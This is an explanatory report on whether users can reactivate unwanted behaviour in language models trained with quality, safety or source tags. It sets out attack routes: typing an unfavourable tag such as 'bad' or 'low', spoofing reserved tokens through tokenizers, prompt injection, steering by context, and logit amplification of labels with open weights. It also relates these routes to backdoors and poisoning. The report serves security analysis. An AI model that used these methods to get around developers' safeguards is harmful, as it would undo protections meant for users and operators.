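# Can users switch on the bad behaviour? Quality, safety and source tags in language model training as a security risk

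## What is a data tag, and who could put one into a prompt?

A data tag, or control tag, is a label that the developer of a language model attaches to a piece of training text. It may indicate the text's quality, safety, source or training context. Tags allow developers to train on text that they do not want the finished model to imitate, such as buggy code and abusive forum posts, which still contain information about programming and about people. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that filtering out all such text makes a model much less capable, so they kept the text and labelled it.

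A model trained on text labelled with tags learns a separate way of writing for each tag, called a tagged mode. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the favourable tag or no tag, and the unwanted mode should not appear. But it remains in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a user who writes or imitates the unfavourable tag in a prompt might bring it back. Whether this works depends partly on the tag's form and on who is writing, because of how text enters a model.

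### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of numbers. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has learned a list of values, called a vector, for each vocabulary entry, and uses it to represent the token in all later computation. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times the size that similar models had at the time. The tokenizer normally runs on the provider's server, so the provider's software chooses the numbers for the characters a person types into a chat window.

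Most training consists of next-token prediction. The probability of a text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is a product of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The model writes by drawing a token from its predicted distribution, appending it to the text and predicting again.

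A language model bases each new prediction on all the text before it, and tags rely on this. Keskar and colleagues put a code c in front of each training sequence, so the model learned p(x | c), which is the same product of next-token probabilities with each one also conditioned on c. Mathematically, c is just another piece of context. It influences the output because it was informative during training, and any other equally informative context could have the same effect.

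### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. One model used in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had already processed 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to predict the next token in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes this as a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers commonly use both methods on the same model, according to *Foundations of Large Language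 Models* (2025).

Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, and developers use it to add a subject or a skill. In one experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 600 million tokens, half from new documents and half repeated from old pretraining text. They then fine-tuned it on 200,000 conversations to teach it the chat format, and finally on 18,447 conversations full of risky advice.

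A developer can add tags at any of these stages. Cui and colleagues placed a quality label in front of documents during pretraining and the same kind of label in the system message during fine-tuning. The stage matters for security because later training can weaken or overwrite what the model learned about a tag, so a result from a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

### How a conversation reaches the model

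An assistant receives the whole conversation as a single stream of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chat template produces this stream. The template is a fixed set of formatting rules that marks where each message begins and ends and names its sender's role. The system prompt, which normally comes first, holds instructions from whoever built the application, such as to discuss only a bank's own products. User messages follow. Tool messages carry whatever a program has fetched, such as a web page or an email.

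Most templates use reserved tokens as their markers, which are vocabulary entries that the developer has set aside for one function, each with its own learned vector. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-weight model Qwen3, where the marker that opens a message is spelled with twelve characters. Those characters can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the log shows identical text either way.

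Developers also train models to rank messages by sender. OpenAI (2025) sets out a "chain of command" in its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under the usual ranking, the application developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool message. But the model learns this ranking in training, and no physical partition separates the messages in its input. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that "everything is just text", meaning that any token in the input can in principle influence every token of the output.

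### What a tag states

The oldest large-scale example of source tags is CTRL, whose codes named where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular forum. Keskar and colleagues meant users to type these codes and published the model with them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tagged each document with the domain name of its web address for the first 90% of pretraining. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without a tag.

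To tag documents by quality, Cui and colleagues had a second language model score each one on five points, including expertise and accuracy, and turned the overall score into one of five labels from low to high. In another version, they replaced the label with a critique of one or two sentences.

**Safety.** *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random positions, but only in passages that a safety scorer has flagged. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) puts a token directly before individual sentences of hazardous biology.

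**Training context** tags describe the model's situation and do not judge the text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, wrote documents about a special quarantine setting in which an AI system may misbehave for research, and then told the model during fine-tuning that it was in that setting.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. Korbak and colleagues used the same pair of tags, "good" and "bad", to separate polite from offensive text in one experiment, text without personal data from text with it in another, and tidy from untidy Python code in a third. A tag means whatever its scorer measured, so evidence that a model responds to a web address is only indirect evidence about a safety tag, even where the two labels look alike.

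### What form a tag takes

The form of a tag matters more for security than its subject. Suppose a developer wants to mark forum answers that contain invented train times.

- With a *reserved token*, the developer adds entry number 90,001 to the vocabulary and places it before each such answer. The entry has a vector and, in most systems, a spelling that programmers use to refer to it.
- With a *plain-text tag*, the developer writes "Reliability: poor" on the line above each answer. The tokenizer splits these words like any others.
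- With a *whole system prompt*, the developer turns the answers into conversations and opens each one with "You are a station clerk who makes up departure times." Inoculation prompting works this way: the prompt asks for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, and the developer leaves it out in use.

A tag can take any form, whatever it describes. Korbak and colleagues made their tags reserved tokens, whereas Cui and colleagues kept theirs as ordinary text so that the vocabulary would not change. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two forms by putting a new token inside an English system prompt, so a user who cannot produce the token can still type the English around it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used a new token as the entire system prompt, which leaves no English for a user to type.

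### Who could supply it

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker controls. The four people who matter here differ mainly in which part of the token stream they can write.

| Person | What they control | Reserved token | Plain-text tag | Whole system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The text of their own messages | Only if the server's tokenizer converts typed characters into the reserved number | Yes | The wording, but inside a user message |
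| Application developer | The system prompt, and often the rest of what the application sends | On the same condition, or if the service accepts token numbers directly | Yes | Yes, in its proper place |
| Outsider | Text in a document, email or tool result that the model reads | Only if the tokenizer converts it there | Yes | The wording, but inside a document or tool message |
| Holder of open weights | Parameters, tokenizer, template and every message | Yes, if the published vocabulary still contains it | Yes | Yes, in its proper place |

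The condition in the reserved-token column matters a great deal. Edelman and colleagues describe reserved tokens as markers that only the template can introduce. That is the intended design, but Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers in *Nameless Tokenization* and found that all of them convert a typed marker into the reserved token by default. They studied the markers that separate messages and tool results. The finding plausibly extends to reserved quality and safety tags, which would pass through the same software, though a provider can leave a training tag out of the tokenizer it deploys.

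Anwar and colleagues name the familiar attacks by adversary and target. A user who gets around the model developer's restrictions is jailbreaking. Direct prompt injection is when a user gets around the application developer's restrictions, and indirect prompt injection is when a third party plants text in a data source. The third party is in the weakest position in one respect, since Zhan and colleagues assume that this attacker controls only a single tool result. Indirect injection is also the attack whose victim is someone other than the person typing.

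The application developer is not one of these adversaries but still belongs in the table. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models distinguishes "operators who build on our API" from end users. Operators write the system prompt, which is where fine-tuning often puts its tags. An operator could therefore reactivate a tagged mode by accident, by writing a system prompt that resembles one from training.

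Lee and colleagues exclude the holder of open weights from their threat model. They assume that the provider runs the tokenizer and that the adversary sees only the model's outputs. This is reasonable for a closed commercial service, but it means their results give no assurance about a model that anyone can download.

The table also leaves out whether a person knows the tag. They must know or guess it before they can supply it. Plain-text tags are easy to guess because they usually describe their function in ordinary language, and five grades from low to high are especially easy. With open weights, the template and its markers are public, as Yang and colleagues point out, so secrecy offers no protection.

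### Three separate questions

A tagged mode is reachable for a person if some input available to them brings it out clearly more often than it appears by default. Experiments rarely test every part of this definition at once, so it helps to separate three questions.

Researchers test whether a tag works as a switch by inserting it themselves and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. They also need to test a model that wasn't trained with the tag, because a capable assistant may follow an instruction it has never seen in training. Africa and Holmes found this with hard-coding, a form of cheating in which a program returns the expected test answers without computing them. Google's Gemma-4-31B hard-coded on 96.9% of held-out problems when given the English label that asks for it, before they had fine-tuned the model, so a high rate after fine-tuning would not show that training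 had made the label a switch.

Whether a person can supply the tag depends mostly on the serving software. Africa and Holmes delete the new token's vectors before deployment, after which the tokenizer splits anything a user types into ordinary tokens. A model can therefore respond strongly to a tag that its chat users cannot enter. Users may also be able to type a tag without triggering the behaviour. When Lee and colleagues typed their token into a question, the model refused slightly more often than before. They had trained it with the token directly before the answer, where a user's question cannot place it.

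A paraphrase of the tag, a translation of it, or a situation that resembles the training context might also trigger the bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that system prompts similar in meaning to their training prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers even when the special token was absent. A provider who blocks only the tag would then leave users other ways to trigger the behaviour.

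### How this differs from a planted backdoor

A model that behaves well until a particular input appears is mechanically similar to a model with a backdoor, but the two differ in who made the behaviour depend on that input. In a poisoning attack, as Anwar and colleagues define it, an adversary alters the training data so that a trigger they chose later produces a behaviour they want. The developer does not know the trigger. Such attacks are cheap because the data often comes from the open web. Anwar and colleagues cite work in computer vision in which about 60 dollars was enough to poison the training data of web-scale models.

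A developer adds a control tag on purpose, to keep unwanted behaviour out of the model's default. No one has tampered with the data, and the user who later exploits the tag had no part in training. Because the developer knows the trigger, they can test it before release, filter it from prompts or remove its vector, which they cannot do with an undiscovered backdoor. But if training has also tied the behaviour to a similar context, the developer may know as little about that second trigger as the victim of a poisoning attack knows about a hidden backdoor.

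## How does training on "good" and "bad" tags create a switch?

Korbak and colleagues introduced control tags for safety in 2023. Their method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" token at the start of nearly every sentence in the training text, and the developer supplies the "good" token when the model is in use.

This kind of training grew out of two earlier lines of work. One was CTRL, a language model trained with codes that mark the source of each text. The other was reinforcement learning from recordings, where a program must learn to act well even though many of the recorded attempts are poor. In *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the model receives a desired total reward along with the past states and actions, and generates actions that should achieve it. The model matched or beat the leading methods of its kind on Atari games and other standard tasks.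 Because the desired reward is an input, whoever sets it could also ask for a low one.

### From a score to a tag

In three experiments, Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in code. They scored every segment with a reward function, a program that rates how acceptable a piece of text is. They put "good" directly before each segment whose score reached a threshold, and "bad" before the rest.

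| Experiment | What the scorer measured | What earned a "good" token |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The probability that a sentence is toxic, according to a classifier called Detoxify | A probability of at most 0.00056 |
| Personal data | Names, addresses, card numbers and similar items per character | No detected item |
| Code style | Breaches of PEP8, the Python style guide, per character | No breach |

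Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked substantially better than giving a whole text one code, as CTRL does. This makes sense for a forum page, where a single tag for the whole page would give an insult and the polite reply below it the same label.

They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss of safety. Their explanation is that ordinary text has no tags, so it differs from the training data when every sentence is tagged. With only 1% of sentences untagged, the model still had very little training in writing a sentence without a tag in front of it.

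### The training objective

Write s₁ to sₙ for the segments of a document and c₁ to cₙ for their tags. Training maximises the log-probability of the whole tagged document:

log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

This is ordinary next-token prediction on text that happens to contain tags. It splits into two terms for each segment:

log p(cᵢ | everything before cᵢ) + log p(sᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it)

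The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and the second trains it to write that sentence given the tag. Neither term lowers the probability of offensive text. After a "bad" tag, the loss falls when the model predicts offensive text more accurately, so training improves the model's offensive writing in the same way as its inoffensive writing.

Korbak and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which does lower the probability of the tokens in low-scoring segments. It greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly affected personal data and code style, and the model trained to avoid toxicity became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

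To use the conditionally trained model, they draw text from the distribution

p(· | c₁ = good)

In the toxicity and personal-data experiments, they also set the probability of both tags to zero while the model generated text. Otherwise the model could produce a "bad" token by itself, because the first term trains it to predict where one occurs, and then continue with the kind of text that follows that tag. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each line, and removed those tokens afterwards. A person who could insert the "bad" tag would sample from p(· | c₁ = bad) without changing the model.

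Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, proved that this dependence on the tag follows from the loss itself. Let C be the context, Y the text that comes next and F a signal computed from that text. The entropy H(Y | C) measures how unpredictable the next text is to someone who knows only the context. A model that ignores F cannot bring its average loss for that text below H(Y | C), whereas a model that uses F can get as low as H(Y | C, F). The gap between them is

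H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

which is the information the signal carries about the text beyond what the context already gives. The model reaches the lower floor only if its predictions match the training text for every combination of context and signal that occurs in training. For Korbak's tags, "every combination" includes each context followed by "bad".

Castillo and colleagues proved this for a model that receives hundreds of descriptive features through a separate channel, not for "good" and "bad" tokens in the text. The argument should carry over to such tokens, because it requires only that the model has access to a signal computed from the upcoming text. Real training doesn't reach the loss floor, so we can't use the theorem to determine how good a particular model's "bad" mode is. But the theorem does imply that more training with the same loss would not remove that mode.

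### What the tags gained

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The toxicity and personal data models trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The code models trained on 1.5 million Python files.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the toxicity scores that the Detoxify classifier gave them. Ordinary training ended at 0.0141 and conditional training at 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. Detoxify had also assigned the tags, so the result shows that the model learned what Detoxify measures, and any kind of abuse that Detoxify misses would have been tagged "good".

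Tagging from the start also worked better than tagging late. On personal data, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that had ordinary training for the first half and tags for the second. Adding the two tag tokens to a half-trained model made it noticeably worse for the next 100 million tokens of training.

Conditional training did little harm to the models' abilities on most tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning, against 72.1 for ordinary training. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage. The exception was code, where conditional training did worse than ordinary training on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs.

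These results explain why a developer might prefer tags to filtering, and there is also some evidence that the bad text itself is useful. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on different proportions of toxic text, without tags. More toxic text made the base model's output more toxic. But it also made the model's internal representation of toxicity more distinct, so toxicity was easier to suppress by adjusting the model's activations during text generation. The benefit therefore depends on someone making that adjustment, much as the benefit of conditional training depends on someone supplying the "good" tag.

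The method was later used on a larger model. Korbak and colleagues cite the technical report on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

Gao and colleagues later applied the same toxicity measurement to source tags. Putting the web address of English Wikipedia in front of the model's output lowered toxicity, and did so more in the model they had trained with addresses than in an ordinary model. The address doesn't describe how polite the text should be, so the effect must come from the kind of text that usually follows it. This is evidence only that a source tag can reduce toxicity, since they report no corresponding test with the address of a site whose pages are abusive.

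### The red team never had the "bad" token

Korbak and colleagues also used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, to attack the models with prompts meant to draw out offensive text, personal data or untidy code. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote new prompts modelled on earlier ones that had worked. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones after the tenth round. But all the models' scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no clear plateau. Korbak and colleagues conclude that an adversary who sees only the outputs can still exploit the models.

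The average also obscures some of the worst cases. Among the most effective prompts that the paper prints, the top one for toxicity drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. On personal data, the conditionally trained model scored higher, at 0.058 against 0.036. It also scored higher on code style, at 0.71 against 0.41, although that score counts faults in the prompt as well as the response. A few printed examples are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that conditional training protects against the single best prompt as well as it does on average.

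In these attacks, the adversary wrote only ordinary sentences and code, never the tags. The researchers always placed "good" before the adversary's prompt and set the probability of "bad" to zero at every step of the response. The experiment therefore covers a user who can type anything except the tags, on a service that always adds "good". It did not test the more direct attack, in which a user supplies "bad".

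The position of "good" may partly explain why the attacks made progress. In training, each tag came directly before the sentence it described. In the attack, the adversary's text came between "good" and the response, and such text seldom followed "good" in training. Korbak and colleagues did not test whether a second "good" directly before the response would have made the model harder to attack.

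### What the "bad" token does

When readers asked about this in an online discussion of the paper, one author replied that they had tried it and that the models do tend to generate toxic text after "bad". So the token works as a switch, at least when the researchers insert it themselves.

The author added that they had set the threshold cautiously, so that only about the safest 5% of sentences were tagged "good" and the other 95% were tagged "bad". Most "bad" sentences were therefore ordinary, and the model does not always write something toxic after that token. The author also said that they had not systematically investigated how the capabilities of the two modes differ. They gave no toxicity rate for "bad", so the size of the difference in toxicity between the modes is unknown.

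The missing capability comparison matters because the "bad" mode had nineteen times as many training sentences as the "good" one, so its text might be more fluent or better informed. If so, users would have a reason to want the "bad" mode unrelated to toxicity, and a developer might too.

The 95% figure fits the toxicity experiment, where the threshold was very strict. In the other two experiments, "bad" marked every segment with at least one detected fault, and "good" marked the rest. A model that had learned the personal-data tags well should therefore produce names, addresses or numbers in almost every sentence after "bad". That would be a much sharper switch than the one for toxicity, but neither the paper nor the discussion reports measuring it.

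### A worked example

Some invented rates make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that 5% of the training sentences carry "good" and that 0.1% of those are toxic. The other 95% carry "bad", and 5% of those are toxic. Suppose also that the model reproduces these rates exactly. Without a tag, it writes like the average of the training text:

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% = 0.005% + 4.75% ≈ 4.76%

| Tag before the text | Toxic output (invented rates) |
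|---|---|
| "good" | 0.1% |
| None | About 4.76% |
| "bad" | 5% |

Replacing "good" with "bad" multiplies the rate of toxic output by fifty, to 5%. A model trained without tags would produce toxic output at nearly the same rate, 4.76%, so in this example the attacker does little more than remove the protection that the tags added.

The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the overall toxicity rate is still 4.76%, but the scorer separates the text more cleanly, so that 95% of sentences are tagged "good" and 0.1% of those are toxic. About 93% of the remaining "bad" sentences must then be toxic. Switching from "good" to "bad" multiplies the rate by more than nine hundred, and the "bad" mode is about twenty times worse than the ordinary model. A more accurate scorer gives the developer more usable "good" text, but it also gives an attacker a purer source of "bad" text.

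The same arithmetic gives an estimate for the real experiment. If the ordinary training score of 0.0141 is a weighted average of a "good" mode at 0.0011 and a "bad" mode with 95% of the weight, the "bad" mode should score about 0.0148, or thirteen times the "good" one. This estimate is rough because the researchers scored whole samples, not single sentences, and their sampling settings favoured likely words. The author says the model "tends" to produce toxic text after "bad", which suggests the true figure may be higher.

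### Why a low default rate says nothing about removal

Two models could both produce toxic text 0.1% of the time in normal use, even if one was trained only on the "good" sentences from the example and the other was trained on all of them, with tags, and is run with "good". Only a test with "bad" would show the difference, because the second model would then produce toxic text 5% of the time, while the first never saw that token in training.

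The default rate measures p(· | good), which places no limit on p(· | bad). A claim that the behaviour has been removed covers every input, including the "bad" tag, so the default rate can't establish it. In the example, the developer could reduce the "good" mode's rate from 0.1% to 0.01% by choosing cleaner sentences for it, and the "bad" mode's rate would stay at about 5%. The ratio between them would grow from 50 to 500, so by that measure the switch would become stronger as the default improved.

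The mixture also shows how text without any tag can move the model. Castillo and colleagues write the untagged prediction as a weighted average over the sources f that the text might come from:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The weights p(f | context) depend on the context, so whoever writes the context influences them. For example, if a model is trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, a few sentences in the style of Reddit could be enough to make it continue in that style.

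In the second version of the invented example, 5% of the text is "bad" and 93% of that "bad" text is toxic. Without a tag, the model produces toxic output 4.76% of the time. If a user opens with a passage that is a hundred times as common in "bad" text as in "good", the odds of "bad" to "good" go from 5:95 to 500:95. This gives the "bad" mode 84% of the weight and raises the rate of toxic output to about 78%, still without a tag. Supplying "good" as an input is meant to stop the user's text from shifting these odds, but the rising scores in the red-team experiment suggest that it does so only in part.

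Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a theorem about prompts in general. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. If the two are distinguishable enough, then for any α above zero there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost like the bad component. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

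(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how much each sentence of the prompt helps to tell the components apart, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may fall short of the bad component's. The weight α appears only inside a logarithm, so making bad behaviour rarer adds little to the prompt's length. For one trait in a Llama 2 chat model, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20. At that value, reducing α a thousandfold adds about a third of a sentence.

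The theorem assumes that the model is such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the bad component from a real model, so they substituted a copy that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts drawn from that copy shifted the chat model towards the bad behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

They did not study tags, but their mixture describes conditional training unusually well, because the developer has divided the text into two components by hand. An ordinary prompt has to build up evidence for the bad component sentence by sentence, but a "bad" token provides nearly all of it at once, because in training the token appeared only before text from that component.

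## Can anyone use a quality or source label written as plain text?

Korbak and colleagues used reserved tokens for their "good" and "bad" labels, and a provider can try to stop users from entering those tokens. Other developers write their labels in ordinary words, such as a grade, a web address or the name of another model. Any user can type these labels. The effect depends on which text carried the label in training. In published tests, the labels mostly led to worse answers, but hardly any of the tests measured whether they led to dangerous ones.

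### Introspective Training

NVIDIA's Introspective Training, from May 2026, uses the five grades from "low" to "high" described earlier. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigns them. It sets each document's overall score itself, without using a fixed formula to combine the five separate scores.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict both the label and the document that follows it. During fine-tuning, Cui and colleagues put the label in the system message and exclude that message from the loss, so the model learns to answer according to the label without learning to write it. Chat users cannot write the system message, so a label they type appears in a different place than it did in fine-tuning.

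Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only two collections of mathematics and code, about 22% of the training text. The average score on eight tests rose from 43.1 with ordinary training to 48.7 with labels. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The score on one test of science questions fell slightly. Cui and colleagues also tried the labels on the ordinary model, so the gain doesn't come just from adding a word to the prompt.

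The claim of up to 2.8 times better compute efficiency comes from a different experiment, which continued training a model after its first 95 billion tokens. On mathematics and programming tests, the labelled runs matched the scores of ordinary training with as little as about 36% of the computation. This figure includes the computation used to run the judge.

The low-grade text was useful too. When Cui and colleagues trained a model on only the top-graded mathematics documents, scores began to fall in the longer runs, probably because the same documents repeated too many times. Scores kept improving in runs that included the lower grades.

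However, without a label at test time, the model did only about as well as an ordinary model. A provider that trains this way therefore has a reason to keep using labels in the finished product, where a user's label might compete with the provider's.

### What the "low" label does

Cui and colleagues report scores for every label in the runs that continued from the 95-billion-token model. One run used a general mixture of text, another only mathematics, and a third only code. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short Python programs.

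| Label in the prompt | General mixture, average of eight tests | Mathematics run, GSM8K | Code run, HumanEval | Code run, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 51.7 | 49.4 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 52.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 46.6 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| None | 46.8 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Ordinary training | 46.8 | 43.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

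On the general mixture, replacing the best label with "low" lowers the model's score by 6.5 points, to almost exactly what it would have been with ordinary training. An attacker who managed this would undo the benefit of the labels but do little else.

On mathematics, by contrast, the "low" label does make the model perform worse than a model trained without labels. With the label, it solved 28.7% of the GSM8K problems, 15 percentage points less.

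In the code run, "low" did better than "high" on both tests, so a label's name is a poor guide to its effect. Cui and colleagues found that the top-graded code, about 3.5% of the total, tended to be templated and narrow in style. They suspect that their general-purpose grading did not distinguish conventional code from good code. Programs written under "high" also failed more often from importing libraries that the test environment lacked, in 11.7% of MBPP attempts compared with 6.3% under "low".

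The bottom rows of the table show that the labelled model scored only 40.1 on MBPP without a label, well below the ordinarily trained model. Every document in its training run had a label, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar, and even "low" improved the score. A researcher who tested whether "low" does harm by comparing it only with no label would conclude that it makes the model much better at programming.

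All of these results come from base models. Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three sets of conversations, with smaller average gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points. They give no scores for "low" after fine-tuning and did not test a label inside a user's message. It is therefore unknown how "low" would affect a finished assistant, which is what most users would be trying to change.

Replacing the labels with the judge's written critiques raised the average on the general mixture from 53.1 to 55.7. To choose a critique for testing, the researchers tried 50 candidates, including some that described inaccurate or badly organised work, and reported the results for the best one.

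Critiques might give an attacker more control than grades do, because a critique can describe a particular fault. A user could write an unfavourable review of an answer before the model writes it. Cui and colleagues list being able to steer the model with descriptive language as an advantage of critiques, but an attacker could also use this to get a bad answer. Cui and colleagues report no separate scores for the unfavourable critiques, so we don't know how closely the model would follow one.

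### Web addresses and the final period without them

Gao and colleagues drop the web addresses for the last 10% of pretraining because a model that always sees an address becomes dependent on it. When they trained a model with addresses throughout and tested it without them, it averaged 50.3 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. On one set of common-sense questions, the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2.

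The final period continues the same training run on new documents, with the learning rate still falling on its original schedule. With it, the average rose to 56.7. An ordinary model needed 50% more training text to reach the same score. Making the final period 20% of training gave almost the same result, and 30% was slightly worse.

The final period makes the address optional, but it does not remove the address's effect. Gao and colleagues ran their steering experiments on models that had already been through it. In one, they put different addresses in front of questions and gave the model no worked examples:

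| Address before the question | Common-sense questions | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| A trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| A 4chan discussion board | 53.6 | 47.8 |

They chose 4chan because it is associated with offensive content. Its address lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, by about one point on these two tests and by two to three points on two others. The trivia site's address raised accuracy by more than the 4chan address lowered it.

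Toxicity is the more obvious concern with such an address, but Gao and colleagues measured it only with Wikipedia's address. Wikipedia supplied only about 0.26% of the documents, yet its address reduced toxicity several-fold, so a source's address can matter even if the source makes up a small share of the text.

Users may not need an address from the training data. Gao and colleagues invented one for each test, such as the address of a nonexistent quiz site, and the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses changed an ordinary model's average by only 0.1. The model trained with addresses had evidently learned something about what they mean, so a list of forbidden sites would not cover every address that could influence it.

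Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the training gain was unchanged. The gain therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, regardless of the label's wording. A developer could use random strings to keep the gain while making the labels very hard to guess. This would be only a partial remedy, because anyone who obtained the list of strings could still use them. Gao and colleagues did not test whether such strings also steer the model.

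### When labels don't help, and how to amplify them

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later found smaller benefits in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, mixing labelled and unlabelled documents throughout instead of saving the unlabelled ones for the end. Full web addresses sped up training, but grades for educational quality did not. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with grades averaged 46.6, against 46.7 for ordinary training. They also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and a different test suite.

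The result for grades seems to conflict with that of Cui and colleagues. One possible reason is that the educational web text was already of high quality, so there were smaller differences for the grades to mark. Cui and colleagues make a similar point about their fine-tuning data, where heavy selection left less room for improvement. If this is right, a quality label is most useful when the training text contains a lot of bad material, which is also when the "low" mode would be worst.

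Fan and colleagues also showed how to strengthen a label's effect. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. They ran the model with and without the label and combined the two sets of scores:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

When γ is 1, the label has its ordinary effect, and a larger γ exaggerates that effect. With a label for fashion blogs and γ set to 2, the model continued a sentence about the assassination of Julius Caesar by blaming his taste in makeup. Labels for topic and format worked well for steering even though they had not sped up training at all, so a label that brings no gain in training can still let users switch on a behaviour.

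This method requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which people have with open weights but not through a chat interface. Someone with the weights could amplify the "low" label, so the scores for "low" in the table are not an upper limit for open models. A negative γ pushes the text away from the label, so someone might also use "high" in reverse. Fan and colleagues include an example with γ at −2, but neither they nor Cui and colleagues tested amplification or reversal with a quality label that anyone would want to misuse.

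### OpenChat's two source labels

An earlier scheme labelled conversations by the model that wrote the answers. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 70,000 user-shared conversations. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. In the chat template, they put the source model's name before "User" and "Assistant" at every turn. After training, they always used the GPT-4 version of the template.

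They also gave the stronger source a higher reward. For a question x, an answer y and a source label c, they derived the best possible model for their training objective:

π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) × exp(r_c / β)

Here π_c is the distribution of answers in the data with label c, r_c is the reward for that source, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Every answer with the same label gets the same reward, so the exponential is a constant for each label and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves π* = π_c. Under the GPT-3.5 label, the ideal model therefore writes exactly as GPT-3.5 did in the training data, however low the reward for that source.

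In practice the reward only sets how much each conversation counts in training. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. The roughly 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations therefore had a total weight of about 6,400, slightly more than that of the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations. The lower weight kept the weaker source from dominating, but the model still got plenty of training in the weaker mode.

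Much of the method's success came from the labels. OpenChat won an average of 77.3% of comparisons with older OpenAI models on three benchmarks. Its win rate fell to 60.5% without the source labels, and to 74.0% with the labels but equal weights. Fine-tuning on only the GPT-4 conversations gave 64.5%, so keeping the weaker conversations helped.

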